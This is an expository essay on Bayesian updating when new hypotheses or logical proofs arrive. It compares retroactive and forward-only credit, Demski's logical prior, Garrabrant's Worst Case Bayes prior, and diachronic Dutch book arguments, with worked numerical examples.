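Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come out positive, which has a probability of 10^−10 for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one. If she began with equal priors, she now considers carelessness over three million times more probable. But five positives are unlikely even for a careless kitchen, and she then thinks that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. If she gives all three hypotheses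 equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times more probable than carelessness, whose probability drops from almost 1 to about 0.0003.

Conditioning cannot produce this drop, because contamination was not on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule to Bayes' rule. The reasoner gives the catch-all a positive prior without specifying its value. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she gives it part of the catch-all's prior and retroactive credit for the old data. The ratio between "careful" and "careless" stays the same.

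The drawback is that every calculation now includes two unknowns, the prior of the catch-all and the probability it gives to the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend that between discoveries the reasoner state only probabilities conditional on the truth being on the current list. They accept that their theory gives no guidance on what to believe without that condition. This limitation seems acceptable. The two-hypothesis reasoner of the last section would have made a safer claim if it had said "0.48, if one of my two hypotheses is right".

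### Keeping the old ratios fixed

Economists reached a similar rule from a different direction. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked in 2013 how people should change their beliefs when they become aware of possibilities they had never considered. Their principle, "reverse Bayesianism", keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

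π_1(E) / π_1(F) = π_0(E) / π_0(F)

for all events E and F that the person could already describe, where π_0 and π_1 are the probabilities before and after. The name fits, because conditioning the new probabilities on the old possibilities gives back the old probabilities. Recent work continues to use the rule. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) assumes it in order to compare the beliefs of a principal, the party who offers a contract, at different levels of awareness about the types of people who might accept. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) makes the same point about statistical models: adding one late leaves the ratios among the earlier ones unchanged.

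The growing mixture obeys reverse Bayesianism in one sense, because the two original hypotheses keep their relative weights when "alternate" is added. But the reasoner could already describe the events "the next bit is a 0" and "the next bit is a 1", and the ratio of their probabilities changes from about 0.9 to more than 30. The rule permits this only if the old possibilities are combinations such as "fair coin, and the next bit is a 0". So one has to decide what counts as an old possibility before applying the rule.

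Another criticism is that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. Suppose the restaurant's cook, rather than the inspector, first suggests that the strips are contaminated. A cook with something to hide has more reason to offer excuses, so the suggestion may count against the kitchen and should change the ratio between "careful" and "careless". *Unforeseen Evidence* splits such changes into an expansion of awareness and an ordinary conditioning step, so the ratio rule holds overall only if the conditioning step is trivial. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) also departs from the rule. It models agents who can reason about their own lack of awareness, and applies the model to cases where one person decides what to disclose to another. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø's original theory left out beliefs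 about becoming aware of more, and that their later work adds them. A reasoner working through a list of programs needs such beliefs.

Even where the ratio rule is right, it does not determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get. The hypothesis's effect on the next prediction depends mostly on that amount.

### Retroactive and forward-only credit compared

With retroactive credit, "alternate" enters the two-hypothesis mixture with 94% of the total weight and lifts the probability of a 0 from 0.48 to 0.97. With forward-only credit, a newcomer gets nothing for the past. Suppose "alternate" enters at 1/64 of the existing total weight, after the other two hypotheses have already been scored on the eight bits. Its share is then 1/65, and the forecast is

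(0.482 + 1/64) / (1 + 1/64) ≈ 0.49.

If the bits keep alternating, the forward-only reasoner catches up, but it needs ten more bits to reach 0.97 because it doesn't use the eight earlier observations. On an endless alternating sequence, its total loss from this point on is log 65, or about 6 bits, compared with about 0.1 bits for the retroactive reasoner.

Now suppose the data are 01101000, the results of tossing a fair coin. After seeing them, someone proposes the program "print 01101000, then 0s for ever". This program also fits all eight bits, so with a weight of 1/64 and retroactive credit it ends up with about 94% of the total weight. The forecast for the next bit again goes to 0.97, though the true probability is 0.5. The expected loss on the next toss is about 2.5 bits, compared with 1 bit under the fair-coin hypothesis. Forward-only credit leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

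| How the newcomer enters | Probability of a 0 after 01010101 ("alternate") | Probability of a 0 after 01101000 (fitted program) |
|---|---|---|
| It does not enter | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Weight 1/64, forward-only credit | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Weight 1/64, retroactive credit | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Weight 1/16,384, retroactive credit | – | 0.52 |

The last row shows how a supporter of Solomonoff induction would answer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a new hypothesis H the prior 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length of the shortest program for it, and then gives H retroactive credit for all old evidence. A program that reproduces eight random bits has to contain them, which makes it about eight bits longer and divides its weight by about 256. This penalty cancels what the program gains by fitting the data. The treatise compares such programs to the epicycles that astronomers added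 to circular orbits to save the Earth-centred model.

On this view, it does not matter whether someone invented a hypothesis to explain the data. Garber and Eells disagree. They say that E does not confirm a theory that a scientist constructed specifically to account for E. The simplicity view seems better here. Someone might come up with "alternate" by looking at 01010101, and it would still be a good explanation. General relativity has no adjustable constant that Einstein could have tuned to Mercury's orbit, so its fit would be impressive even if he had been thinking about Mercury throughout.

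But the penalty protects the reasoner only if the weight reflects the program's length, and a person who chooses a prior after seeing the data can easily give the fitted program too much weight. There are 256 possible strings of eight bits, and each could have prompted its own fitted program. If each program received a weight of 1/64, the weights would add up to 4, but the weights in a mixture can add up to at most 1. So no prior chosen in advance could have given them all that much weight. Weights of 1/16,384 would add up to 1/64, which is within the limit.

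### False hypotheses that keep arriving

One overfitted hypothesis does limited damage, since the next few bits will probably refute it. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked what happens if such hypotheses keep being added forever. They show that once the true hypothesis is on the list, Wenmackers and Romeijn's reasoners still converge to its predictions, as an ordinary Bayesian does, provided that the number of new hypotheses has a finite bound. Without that bound, the reasoners may fail to converge.

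Giving the catch-all a definite prior that newcomers must share does not help. Suppose the data come from a fair coin and "fair coin" is already on the list. The next newcomer gets half of the catch-all's prior, the one after that gets a quarter, and so on. Each newcomer fits all the data up to its arrival perfectly, then makes a lopsided prediction about the next bit. Its prior is half that of the previous newcomer, but each additional toss also halves the probability that "fair coin" gives to the data. In the simplest case, where the other hypotheses treat every toss as even, each newcomer therefore only needs to arrive about one toss after the last to have more than half the total weight and pull the forecast away from 1/2. This keeps happening, so the forecasts never settle.

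Earman worried that theories carved out of the catch-all would get smaller and smaller priors until new ones had no chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the danger is instead that new theories keep getting priors that are too large.

Their remedy, forward-only credit, is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past data exactly the probability that the reasoner's own successive predictions did. The hypothesis then starts with a share equal to its prior, as "alternate" did when it entered with 1/65. Logical inductors, covered in a later section, also credit their traders only for what happens after they start trading.

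A version of the regret bound explains why this works. Suppose the true hypothesis H* has share w* at some point, and later newcomers enter with shares s_1, s_2 and so on. Each entry multiplies the share of H* by 1 − s_i, so the probability that the reasoner's successive predictions give to the data x from then on is at least

w* × (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × H*(x).

If the shares have a finite sum, the product of the factors stays above some positive number, so the reasoner's regret relative to the truth is bounded no matter how many hypotheses are added. With retroactive credit, each new hypothesis can receive more than half the total, in which case the product shrinks to zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that with their rule, once the true hypothesis has been added, the forecasts for the next bit converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever process generates the new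 hypotheses. They conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

The counterexample relies on new hypotheses whose content and weights depend on the data, so it does not show that retroactive credit always fails. In the approximation to Solomonoff induction, the choice of universal machine fixes every program's initial weight before the first bit arrives. If the programs the reasoner has not yet considered have total initial weight w, then by Ville's inequality, the chance that their combined weight, with full retroactive credit, ever reaches that of the true hypothesis is at most w divided by the true hypothesis's initial weight. As the reasoner works through the list of programs, w shrinks to zero, and so does this chance.

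Whether to give retroactive credit therefore depends on where the weights come from. If a rule fixes them independently of the data, retroactive credit is safe and uses all the evidence, but scientists seldom have such a rule. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that one can still set a prior afterwards from base rates and other objective information, which is sometimes true. Forward-only credit, however, avoids two possible errors. Sterkenburg and de Heide mention the worry that evidence which suggested a hypothesis, and probably influenced its prior, then counts a second time. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* adds that people who fit a theory to old evidence may overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

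In 1915, however, ignoring old evidence would have denied general relativity any credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. Support for the theory would have had to come from new observations, such as those of the 1919 solar eclipse. Glymour conjectures that the British would not have mounted their eclipse expedition without the argument from Mercury. A reasoner who ignores old evidence may therefore also choose the wrong theories to test.

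Forward-only credit does not turn the second update into conditioning either. When "alternate" enters with a share of 1/65, the forecast for the next bit hardly changes, but the probability that the bits will alternate forever rises from zero to 0.015, and conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero.

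## Assuming an axiom or conditioning on it: Demski's prior over theories

If a reasoner adds an axiom instead of a hypothesis, we can calculate both updates exactly and compare them. Demski's prior is the natural test case.

### Building a theory at random

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, gives a probability to every sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language with "for all" and "there exists". The probabilities come from a random process that builds a theory, meaning a set of sentences taken to be true:

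1. Draw a sentence at random, with simpler sentences more likely.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with all the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

P(A) is the chance that the process ever keeps A. To start from a set of axioms T, one puts T in the theory before the first draw.

A random grammar generates the sentences symbol by symbol. To number a variable, for instance, it can add each of the ten digits with chance 1/11 and stop with chance 1/11. Long sentences are therefore rare, but every sentence has some chance of coming up. The workshop note *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) uses a simpler rule, in which the chance of drawing a sentence of length ℓ is proportional to 2^−ℓ.

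Every sentence A eventually comes up. If A is consistent with the theory so far, the process adds it. If not, the theory already implies "not A", so nothing added later can conflict with "not A", and the process adds "not A" the next time it comes up. The finished theory therefore contains exactly one of A and "not A", along with everything that follows from its other sentences. P is coherent because every finished theory contains all theorems and no contradictions, and because P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). This equation holds because a finished theory that contains A also contains exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B", while a theory without A contains neither.

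Any consistent sentence could be drawn first, so each has positive probability, and one can condition on it without dividing by zero. Hahn lists a similar property among the workshop's aims, meant to keep a prior from almost ruling out a sentence that may turn out to be true.

In the mailing-list discussion *prior over assertions*, Demski (2009) noted that a prior of this kind could be approximated "like the Solomonoff distribution" and asked whether the two were equivalent. The 2012 paper conjectures a looser relation to a variant of Solomonoff's mixture whose programs may fill in the bits of a sequence in any order. If the conjecture is right, each prior needs at most some constant multiple of the evidence that the other needs to reach the same conclusion.

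### Two thirds or five eighths

Suppose the grammar can produce only four sentences, A, "not A", B and "not B", each with probability 1/4, and that A and B are logically independent. With no axioms, A is as likely to come up before "not A" as after it, and the same is true of B, so each of the four combinations of truth values has probability 1/4. These are the same probabilities as under the coin-tossing rule in the opening section, and conditioning on "A or B" again gives P(A) = 2/3 and P(A and B) = 1/3.

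If the theory contains "A or B" from the start, the process keeps whichever of the four sentences it draws first, because none of them conflicts with "A or B" on its own.

| First sentence drawn | Chance | Effect on the other | A and B | A and not B | B and not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B still open | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| not A | 1/4 | B must be true | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | A still open | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
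| not B | 1/4 | A must be true | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

So P(A) is 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, and P(A and B) is 1/4. The coin-tossing rule gave 1/2 to the sentence it settled first and 3/4 to the other. Demski's process settles A first with probability 1/2, so P(A) is the average of those two values.

The two methods differ in how they treat a run that draws "not A" and then "not B". Conditioning discards the whole run. With the axiom in place, the process discards only "not B", keeps "not A", and continues until it draws B. Every run that would have made both sentences false now makes exactly one of them true, so the probability of "A and B" stays at 1/4, while the other two remaining combinations each rise from 1/4 to 3/8.

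In the repaired version, a reasoner who starts with "A or B" as an axiom and then conditions on A gives B a probability of 1/4 divided by 5/8, or 2/5. Without the axiom, the probability of B given A is 1/2. The difference is odd, because A already implies "A or B", so the axiom adds no information once A is known. Conditioning on both sentences, in either order, gives 1/2, which is a good reason to prefer conditioning here.

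The full grammar can also draw "A or B" itself. This brings the two updates closer together, because some runs draw "A or B" first and then continue exactly as if it had been an axiom. Suppose we add "A or B" and its negation to the pool, so that each of the six sentences has a chance of 1/6. With no axioms, "A and B" then has probability 10/48, the two combinations where only one of A and B is true have 11/48 each, and the combination where neither is true has 16/48. Conditioning on "A or B" gives A a probability of 21/32, or about 0.656, while the axiom still gives 0.625. If the two new sentences were each ten times as likely as any of the others, conditioning would give about 0.635.

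Hahn describes a case in which assuming a statement and conditioning on it are nearly the same, and the result is still bad. The statement is that exactly 90% of a list of unrelated sentences, numbered up to 10^100, are true. Conditioned on it, Demski's prior gives a probability of about 0.5, rather than the expected value of about 0.9, to any sentence whose number has a short description. The process tends to draw such sentences early and settles them like fair coin tosses. It uses up the allowed number of false sentences only after about 2 × 10^99 tosses, and must then make the rest true.

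Hahn calls this conditioning, although tossing coins until the quota runs out is how the process handles an axiom. The distinction makes little difference here, because so many fair tosses would almost never come out exactly 90% true by chance. In nearly every run where the statement is true, then, the process drew it, or something that implies it, as a sentence. The note credits Paul Christiano with first raising the problem. It suggests that closing the gap between the two updates would not be enough to make the prior a good one.

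### Where the second update enters

No program can carry out the second step of the process, because no general method can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates this step by limiting the search for contradictions to a time t. To estimate P(A), the program draws repeated samples. It starts each sample with an empty theory and adds random sentences one at a time, removing the latest sentence if it finds a contradiction within time t. The sample ends when the theory contains A or "not A", and the program increases t before starting the next one. Its estimate of P(A) is the share of samples that ended with A.

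Any contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so a long enough search will find it. As t grows, the chance that a sample contains an undetected contradiction shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the samples counted are then consistent, so the estimate converges to P(A).

Suppose A and B are complicated sentences, and "A or B" is a truth of logic whose proof takes a million steps to find. While t is below a million, the program accepts theories that contain both "not A" and "not B", and in the four-sentence example its estimate of P(A) stays near 1/2. Once t is large enough, the program removes whichever of the two comes second and draws again, so new samples end with A 5/8 of the time. The estimate moves gradually toward 5/8 because the program keeps its old samples in the count. After a thousand samples before the change and a thousand after it, the estimate is about 0.56. Conditioning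 the old probabilities on the theorem would have given 2/3.

Until the program finds a proof of a theorem, it treats the theorem like any sentence that the axioms leave open. Demski saw this as a partial answer to the problem of logical omniscience. For example, if the proof of a general law is too long to find, the law's probability still tends to rise as the program confirms more of its instances. Demski admits that this tendency is hard to make precise, and that the law's probability does not approach 1 as the number of confirmed instances grows.

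*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) objects that convergence in the limit guarantees very little about any particular stage. A program could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof, and still converge. Suppose a computation f, given any number n, returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever. A sensible reasoner would give "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before running f.

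Garrabrant and colleagues get this kind of behaviour from the modified version of Demski's prior, which draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list. A single draw can therefore add a general pattern, such as "f(n) is not both 0 and 1" for every n, and later lists must be consistent with it to be accepted. They prove that the approximations eventually conform to any such pattern of exclusive alternatives that a fast program can generate, even if the shortest proofs of its instances grow in length extremely quickly.

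The guarantee concerns how many stages this takes, not how long each stage runs. In the version that *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes, the number of steps allowed for finding contradictions at stage t is a tower of t twos, each the exponent of the one below. That is 65,536 steps for t = 4 and a number with nearly 20,000 digits for t = 5.

The modified prior keeps the mismatch between the two updates, because it too repairs runs instead of discarding them. *The two update problem part 3* adds that a program can print sentences about only some matters and leave the rest undecided, and Demski thought the prior would learn poorly as a result.

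### Defining the mismatch away

The easy repair from the opening section defines P_T(A) as P_∅(A | T). Demski called it an ad hoc patch that misses the point, because it doesn't change how proofs are handled.

The toy example supports this complaint. After the patch, A has probability 2/3 if we treat "A or B" as an axiom. If "A or B" is instead a truth of logic, we don't condition on it, because the process that defines P_∅ already takes account of it by discarding single sentences, and A has probability 5/8. The same constraint therefore has different effects depending on whether it counts as logic or as an additional assumption. To avoid this, one would have to start from a prior that does not respect the truths of logic and condition on them as well. Demski later tried this, partly because of Christiano's paradox of ignorance, which the next section covers.

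The patch has a separate difficulty when T is infinite. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, since it includes one instance of mathematical induction for each property that its language can express. Their joint probability may be zero, in which case the conditioning formula is undefined because it divides by zero. One might condition on the first n axioms and take the limit as n grows, but the limit can depend on the order of the axioms.

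Suppose A and the sentences in two infinite sequences, R_1, R_2, … and Q_1, Q_2, …, are all independent under a prior, each with probability 1/2. Conditioning on "A implies R_1" removes half of the cases in which A is true and none of the others, so it halves the odds of A. Conditioning on "not A implies Q_1" doubles them. If the axioms are all the sentences of these two kinds and we alternate between the kinds, the odds keep returning to even. If we instead take two of the first kind for each one of the second, the odds shrink towards zero, even though both orders eventually include every axiom.

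The modified prior avoids the problem for Peano arithmetic. A program can print all of the theory's axioms, so a single draw can add them all at once, and their joint probability is positive. The same is true of any consistent set of axioms that a program can list. If such a theory does not prove A, some program prints its axioms together with "not A", so the probability of A conditional on the theory stays below 1, as it should.

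### No conditional probability for every theory

Garrabrant asked whether some definition of P(A | T) could work for all consistent theories, including those that no program can list. It should satisfy three conditions:

- If T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
- P(A and R | T) = P(R | T) × P(A | T and R).
- If A implies every sentence in a set S, adding S to T does not lower the probability of A.

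The second condition is the conditioning rule without the division. When S is finite, the third condition follows from the second. Let C be the conjunction of the sentences in S. Since A implies C, "A and C" is equivalent to A, so P(A | T) = P(C | T) × P(A | T and C), and P(C | T) is at most 1. For an infinite S, the third condition is a separate assumption.

Garrabrant proved that any P satisfying all three conditions sometimes assigns probability 1 to a sentence the theory does not prove. The proof builds a theory that gradually drives the probability of some sentence to zero without refuting it.

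Take a sentence A that logic neither proves nor refutes, and start with no axioms. At each stage n, choose a sentence R_n that is still undecided given A and the axioms so far, such as a statement about something they do not mention. The probability of A is split between "A and R_n" and "A and not R_n", so at least one of these has at most half of it. If only the second does, replace R_n with its negation, so that "A and R_n" always has at most half the probability of A. Then add the axiom "A implies R_n".

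This axiom rules out "A and not R_n" but no case in which A is false, because an implication with a false first part counts as true. Each axiom therefore at least halves the odds of A against "not A". If the odds start at 1 to 1, they are at most 1 to 1,024 after ten axioms and about 1 to a million after twenty.

Let T be the theory with all infinitely many axioms. "Not A" implies every one of them, so by the third condition the probability of "not A" given T is at least as high as at any finite stage. It must therefore be 1, unless the probability of A was already 1 at the start. But T does not prove "not A", because A and all the R_n can be true together. T does not prove A either, because its axioms all hold if A is false. So P assigns probability 1 to something unproved, either to "not A" given T or to A before there were any axioms.

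Like Putnam's argument against computable predictors, the construction always selects the alternative to which the prior gives less probability. Applied to the modified Demski prior, it produces a theory that no program can list. If a program could list it, another could print the theory together with A. The two would then have positive joint probability, and the odds of A would not shrink to zero. One can reasonably object that nobody will ever adopt axioms that no program can list, but this objection doesn't apply to a prior like the fair coins above. There the axioms are "A implies R_n" for every n, and a short program prints them all.

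Garrabrant left open whether the theorem still holds without the third condition. Without it, the probability of "not A" could fall in going from all the finite stages to the complete theory, even though "not A" implies every axiom of that theory.

### A weaker demand

The third condition also makes sense on its own, as a requirement on priors that do not treat axioms by conditioning. Garrabrant called a logical prior monotonic if adding consequences of a sentence to the axioms never lowers its probability. In symbols, if T proves that A implies every sentence in S, then

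P_T(A) ≤ P_{T∪S}(A).

Monotonicity requires only that a statement not become less credible because its consequences turn out to be true. Conditioning satisfies this requirement and also determines the size of the change, since P(A | S) = P(A) / P(S) whenever A implies S and P(S) is positive.

Demski's prior is monotonic. The proof uses one infinite sequence of random draws twice, first starting from T and then from T with S added. Suppose the first run ends with a theory that contains all of S. Then every sentence it kept is consistent with S, so the second run keeps it too. Every sentence the first run discarded conflicted with the theory built so far, so the second run discards it too. The two runs therefore end with the same theory, and a sentence A is in both or neither.

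Now suppose the first run ends with a theory that rejects some sentence in S. A implies that sentence, so the theory does not contain A. Since no sequence of draws yields A in the first run but not in the second, P_T(A) is at most P_{T∪S}(A).

In the four-sentence example, Demski's prior barely satisfies monotonicity. "A and B" implies "A or B", but the probability of "A and B" is 1/4 with or without the axiom. Monotonicity therefore allows a hypothesis's probability to stay the same when an uncertain consequence of it proves true, as in Glymour's problem of old evidence. It also allows the odd result that the redundant axiom lowers the probability of B to 2/5. But it excludes some priors that look attractive at first.

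### A prior that fails the test

Garrabrant's Worst Case Bayes prior, which *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* sets out, does not use a random process. Give each sentence A a positive weight μ(A), with smaller weights for longer sentences. The score of a probability assignment P in a model is the sum of

- μ(A) × log P(A) for each sentence A that is true in the model, and
- μ(A) × log(1 − P(A)) for each sentence A that is false in it.

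This is the negative of the log loss from the section on Solomonoff induction, with a weight for each sentence. If the weights add up to 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, giving every sentence a probability of 1/2 scores −1 in every model. The prior is the assignment with the highest score in its worst model, as if an opponent chose the model after seeing the probabilities.

Exactly one assignment achieves this maximum, and it is coherent. If P(A) differed from P(A and B) + P(A and not B), some change to the three probabilities would raise the score by the same amount in every model, so the assignment would not be the maximum. More generally, an assignment is coherent exactly when no change can improve its score in all models by at least some fixed amount. The largest such improvement measures how incoherent an unfinished approximation is.

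*Worst Case Bayes Open Problems* proposes a way to approximate the prior. The method starts by giving every sentence a probability of 1/2, then runs a theorem-prover that finds truths of the form "exactly one of these sentences is true". After finding each truth, it shifts the probabilities of the listed sentences so that they add up to 1, in the only way that keeps the score the same in every model. This is a second update with an explicit rule for absorbing a proof, and it differs from conditioning.

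Suppose the theorem-prover proves that exactly one of X, Y and Z is true, and X has four times the weight of each of the others. The rule shifts the probabilities of the lighter sentences further, giving about 0.44 to X and 0.28 each to Y and Z. A reasoner who treated the three as independent fair coins and conditioned on the same theorem would give each 1/3.

Garrabrant expected the procedure to converge to the prior if the theorem-prover was well behaved, but had no proof. The score rises with each correction and cannot rise without limit, so it converges. The probabilities of particular sentences might still keep changing, because the procedure could push the remaining errors into ever longer sentences, which carry little weight. So it remained open whether the prior is approximable at all.

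Its failure of monotonicity is easier to prove. Let A and B be simple, independent sentences with large weights. Let the four conjunctions A∧B, A∧¬B, ¬A∧B and ¬A∧¬B have much smaller weights, and all other sentences negligible weights. With no axioms, the prior gives A and B probability 1/2 each and the four conjunctions 1/4 each.

Now add "A or B" as an axiom. The opponent can no longer choose a model in which both are false, but can still make either one false. If the prior raised both probabilities above 1/2, it would do better in models where both are true and worse in models where only one is. The worst case would get worse, so A and B stay close to 1/2. But the axiom means that exactly one of A and "B and not A" is true, so "B and not A" must also have a probability close to 1/2. The same argument applies to "A and not B". Almost nothing is left for "A and B". (Garrabrant's proof sketch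 at one point gives the axiom as "A and B", evidently a slip for "A or B".)

For example, if each conjunction has a hundredth of the weight of A, the assignment with the best worst-case score gives "A and B" a probability of about 0.02.

| Treatment of "A or B" | P(A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| No axiom | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Conditioning | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Axiom in Demski's prior | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Axiom in Worst Case Bayes | 0.51 | 0.02 |

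A reasoner who uses Worst Case Bayes and assumes "A or B" becomes nearly certain that A and B are not both true, even though "A and B" implies the new axiom and nothing suggests that A and B exclude each other. Garrabrant abandoned the prior for this reason, since Demski's prior was already an example of a monotonic logical prior.

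## Two objections: a sure loss in bets, and an advantage in knowing less

One can drop a prior that fails a test, as Garrabrant did, but two objections to second updates, the belief changes that come from more computation, apply whatever the prior. The first is that a reasoner that changes its probabilities without conditioning may accept a series of bets that loses money however things turn out. The second comes from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, in which the reasoner that has proved more learns less from the same observations.

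### Bets against a planned change of mind

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. The argument depends on reading probabilities as prices, so that someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned in passing that anyone who violates the axioms of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

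Ramsey's betting argument applies only to the beliefs a person holds at one time. David Lewis found a version that covers changes of belief, called a diachronic Dutch book, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It guarantees a loss for someone who commits in advance to responding to evidence by a rule other than conditioning.

Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case in which the victim loses two cents. She gives E a probability of 0.2, and A a probability of 0.5 conditional on E, but her rule will take A to 0.6 if she learns E. The bookmaker offers her three bets:

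1. She pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true.
2. She sells the bookmaker a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents. If E turns out to be false, they cancel the sale.
3. If E turns out to be true, she buys a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents, which is now her fair price.

If E is false, she loses the 2 cents she paid for the first ticket. If E is true, she gains 8 cents on that ticket but loses 10 by selling A at 50 cents and buying it back at 60, so she is again down 2 cents. In general, the sure loss is P(E) times the gap between P(A | E) and the probability her rule prescribes, and she can avoid it only by conditioning.

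### Buying at 48 cents and selling at 97

The forecaster of alternating bits seems even easier to exploit. After 01010101, it prices a ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is 0 at about 48 cents. Once it has added "alternate", it prices the same ticket at about 97 cents. A bookmaker who knows that the forecaster will run "alternate" next can buy the ticket before the run and sell it back afterward, making about 49 cents whatever the next bit is. No evidence arrives between the two trades, so the bookmaker does not need a side bet on E.

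But the bookmaker needs to know which program comes next. Suppose the forecaster already has three hypotheses, and the next program is the one that prints 01010101 and then 1s forever. The price then falls from 97 cents to 78, and a bookmaker who bought in the hope of another rise loses 19 cents. Losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality, since even a perfectly coherent bettor can lose bets on a die to someone who has looked under the cup.

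One might object that this bookmaker has no secret information, because the forecaster also has the list of programs and the next program's prediction follows from it. But the forecaster can learn that prediction only by running the program, which is the update in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar difficulty with Ramsey's argument, where making book against someone may require knowing a very complicated logical truth. Anyone who assigns probability 1/10 to each value of an unknown digit of pi faces a sure loss if "sure" means guaranteed by logic, but may not if it means foreseeable using only that person's knowledge. The second meaning seems to give the better test of a limited reasoner, because the first requires logical omniscience again.

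On that reading, the key question is whether the forecaster can predict which way its own price will move. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, Bas van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they might later hold. A stricter version, which Huttegger discusses, requires the present probability to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is.

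Suppose the forecaster knows only that the next program has weight 1/64 and fits all eight bits. If the program predicts a 0, the price will go to 97 cents, and if it predicts a 1, the price will go to 3 cents. The average is 48 cents only if the forecaster thinks the program has about a 48% chance of predicting a 0. If so, a bookmaker who knows no more than the forecaster has no expected profit. But if the forecaster knows that "alternate" is next and can see what it predicts, the only possible later price is 97 cents, so the average can't be 48.

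Most real cases would fall in between. A forecaster that knows its list starts with short programs may also know that short programs that fit 01010101 usually output a 0 next. It should then expect its price to rise, which is a reason to raise it at once.

A bookmaker can also make a book against the two-hypothesis forecaster without inside knowledge. The forecaster gives probability zero to every particular infinite sequence, so by its own probabilities it loses nothing by giving away a ticket that pays $1 if the bits alternate forever. The bookmaker can ask for free tickets on as many computable sequences beginning with 01010101 as he likes. If the forecaster then stops observing and works through its list, it will eventually run a program for each of these sequences, and each ticket will acquire a positive price. The bookmaker needs to know only that the forecaster intends to go through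 the whole list, which the forecaster also knows. The reply about inside knowledge therefore applies to the price of 48 cents but not to the price of zero. The forecaster can protect itself by stating probabilities only on the condition that the truth is on its present list, as Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend. It would then decline the bookmaker's request.

### How much the betting argument can show

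Lewis and Teller's Dutch book also requires the victim to have a rule for changing probabilities. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* points out that the strategy does not work against someone who learns B and only then chooses new probabilities, by whatever means, because the bookmaker does not know beforehand which bets to offer. Van Fraassen inferred that rationality does not require anyone to follow a rule, but does require those who follow one to condition. This helps a human mathematician more than a computer program, because a program is a rule, even if nobody has announced it.

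Maher (1992) argues in *Diachronic Rationality* that Reflection is not a requirement of rationality and that the Dutch book argument for it is fallacious. Maher accepts a weaker principle, that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change that violates Reflection. A person who expects to be overconfident after three drinks need not be overconfident now, but she would be unwise to choose the drinks as a way of forming opinions. The forecaster chooses to run its next program, so the weaker principle could apply to it, but running a program usually makes the forecaster better informed.

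Conditioning is not always safe either. Huttegger discusses a case in which a person approaches who may be an old friend or a stranger. You will recognise the friend, but a stranger will leave you unsure. Suppose you start at 1/2 for "friend" and condition only on what you recognise. Your price for a ticket that pays $1 if the person is your friend rises from 50 cents to $1 if you recognise the friend and stays at 50 cents otherwise, so a bookmaker who buys the ticket from you now and sells it back later can gain but cannot lose. The usual theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Gallow argues that diachronic Dutch book arguments for conditioning are invalid, while Huttegger doubts that a case like this is genuine learning. A program has the same weakness if it raises a sentence's probability when it finds a proof but never lowers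 it when a long search fails.

The sure loss is better understood as a symptom of valuing one thing in two ways than as the fault itself. The forecaster can refuse to bet, and it could also profit if a customer sold it a ticket at 48 cents and bought it back at 97. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the general version of this a "Czech Book": the same incoherent prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. Valuing the ticket in two ways is a fault to the extent that the forecaster could have known the later value when it quoted the earlier one.

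### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey went further and denied that rational changes of belief have to be conditioning at all. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* presents Jeffrey's view as a close relative of logical induction. It contrasts the view with "dogmatic probabilism", which adds three assumptions to coherence:

- Only observations give a reason to change one's probabilities.
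- Whoever observes E becomes certain of E.
- Observing E leaves all probabilities conditional on E unchanged. This is called rigidity.

Conditioning follows from the last two assumptions. After the observation, P′(E) = 1, so P′(A) = P′(A | E), which equals P(A | E) by rigidity. Jeffrey rejected all three assumptions.

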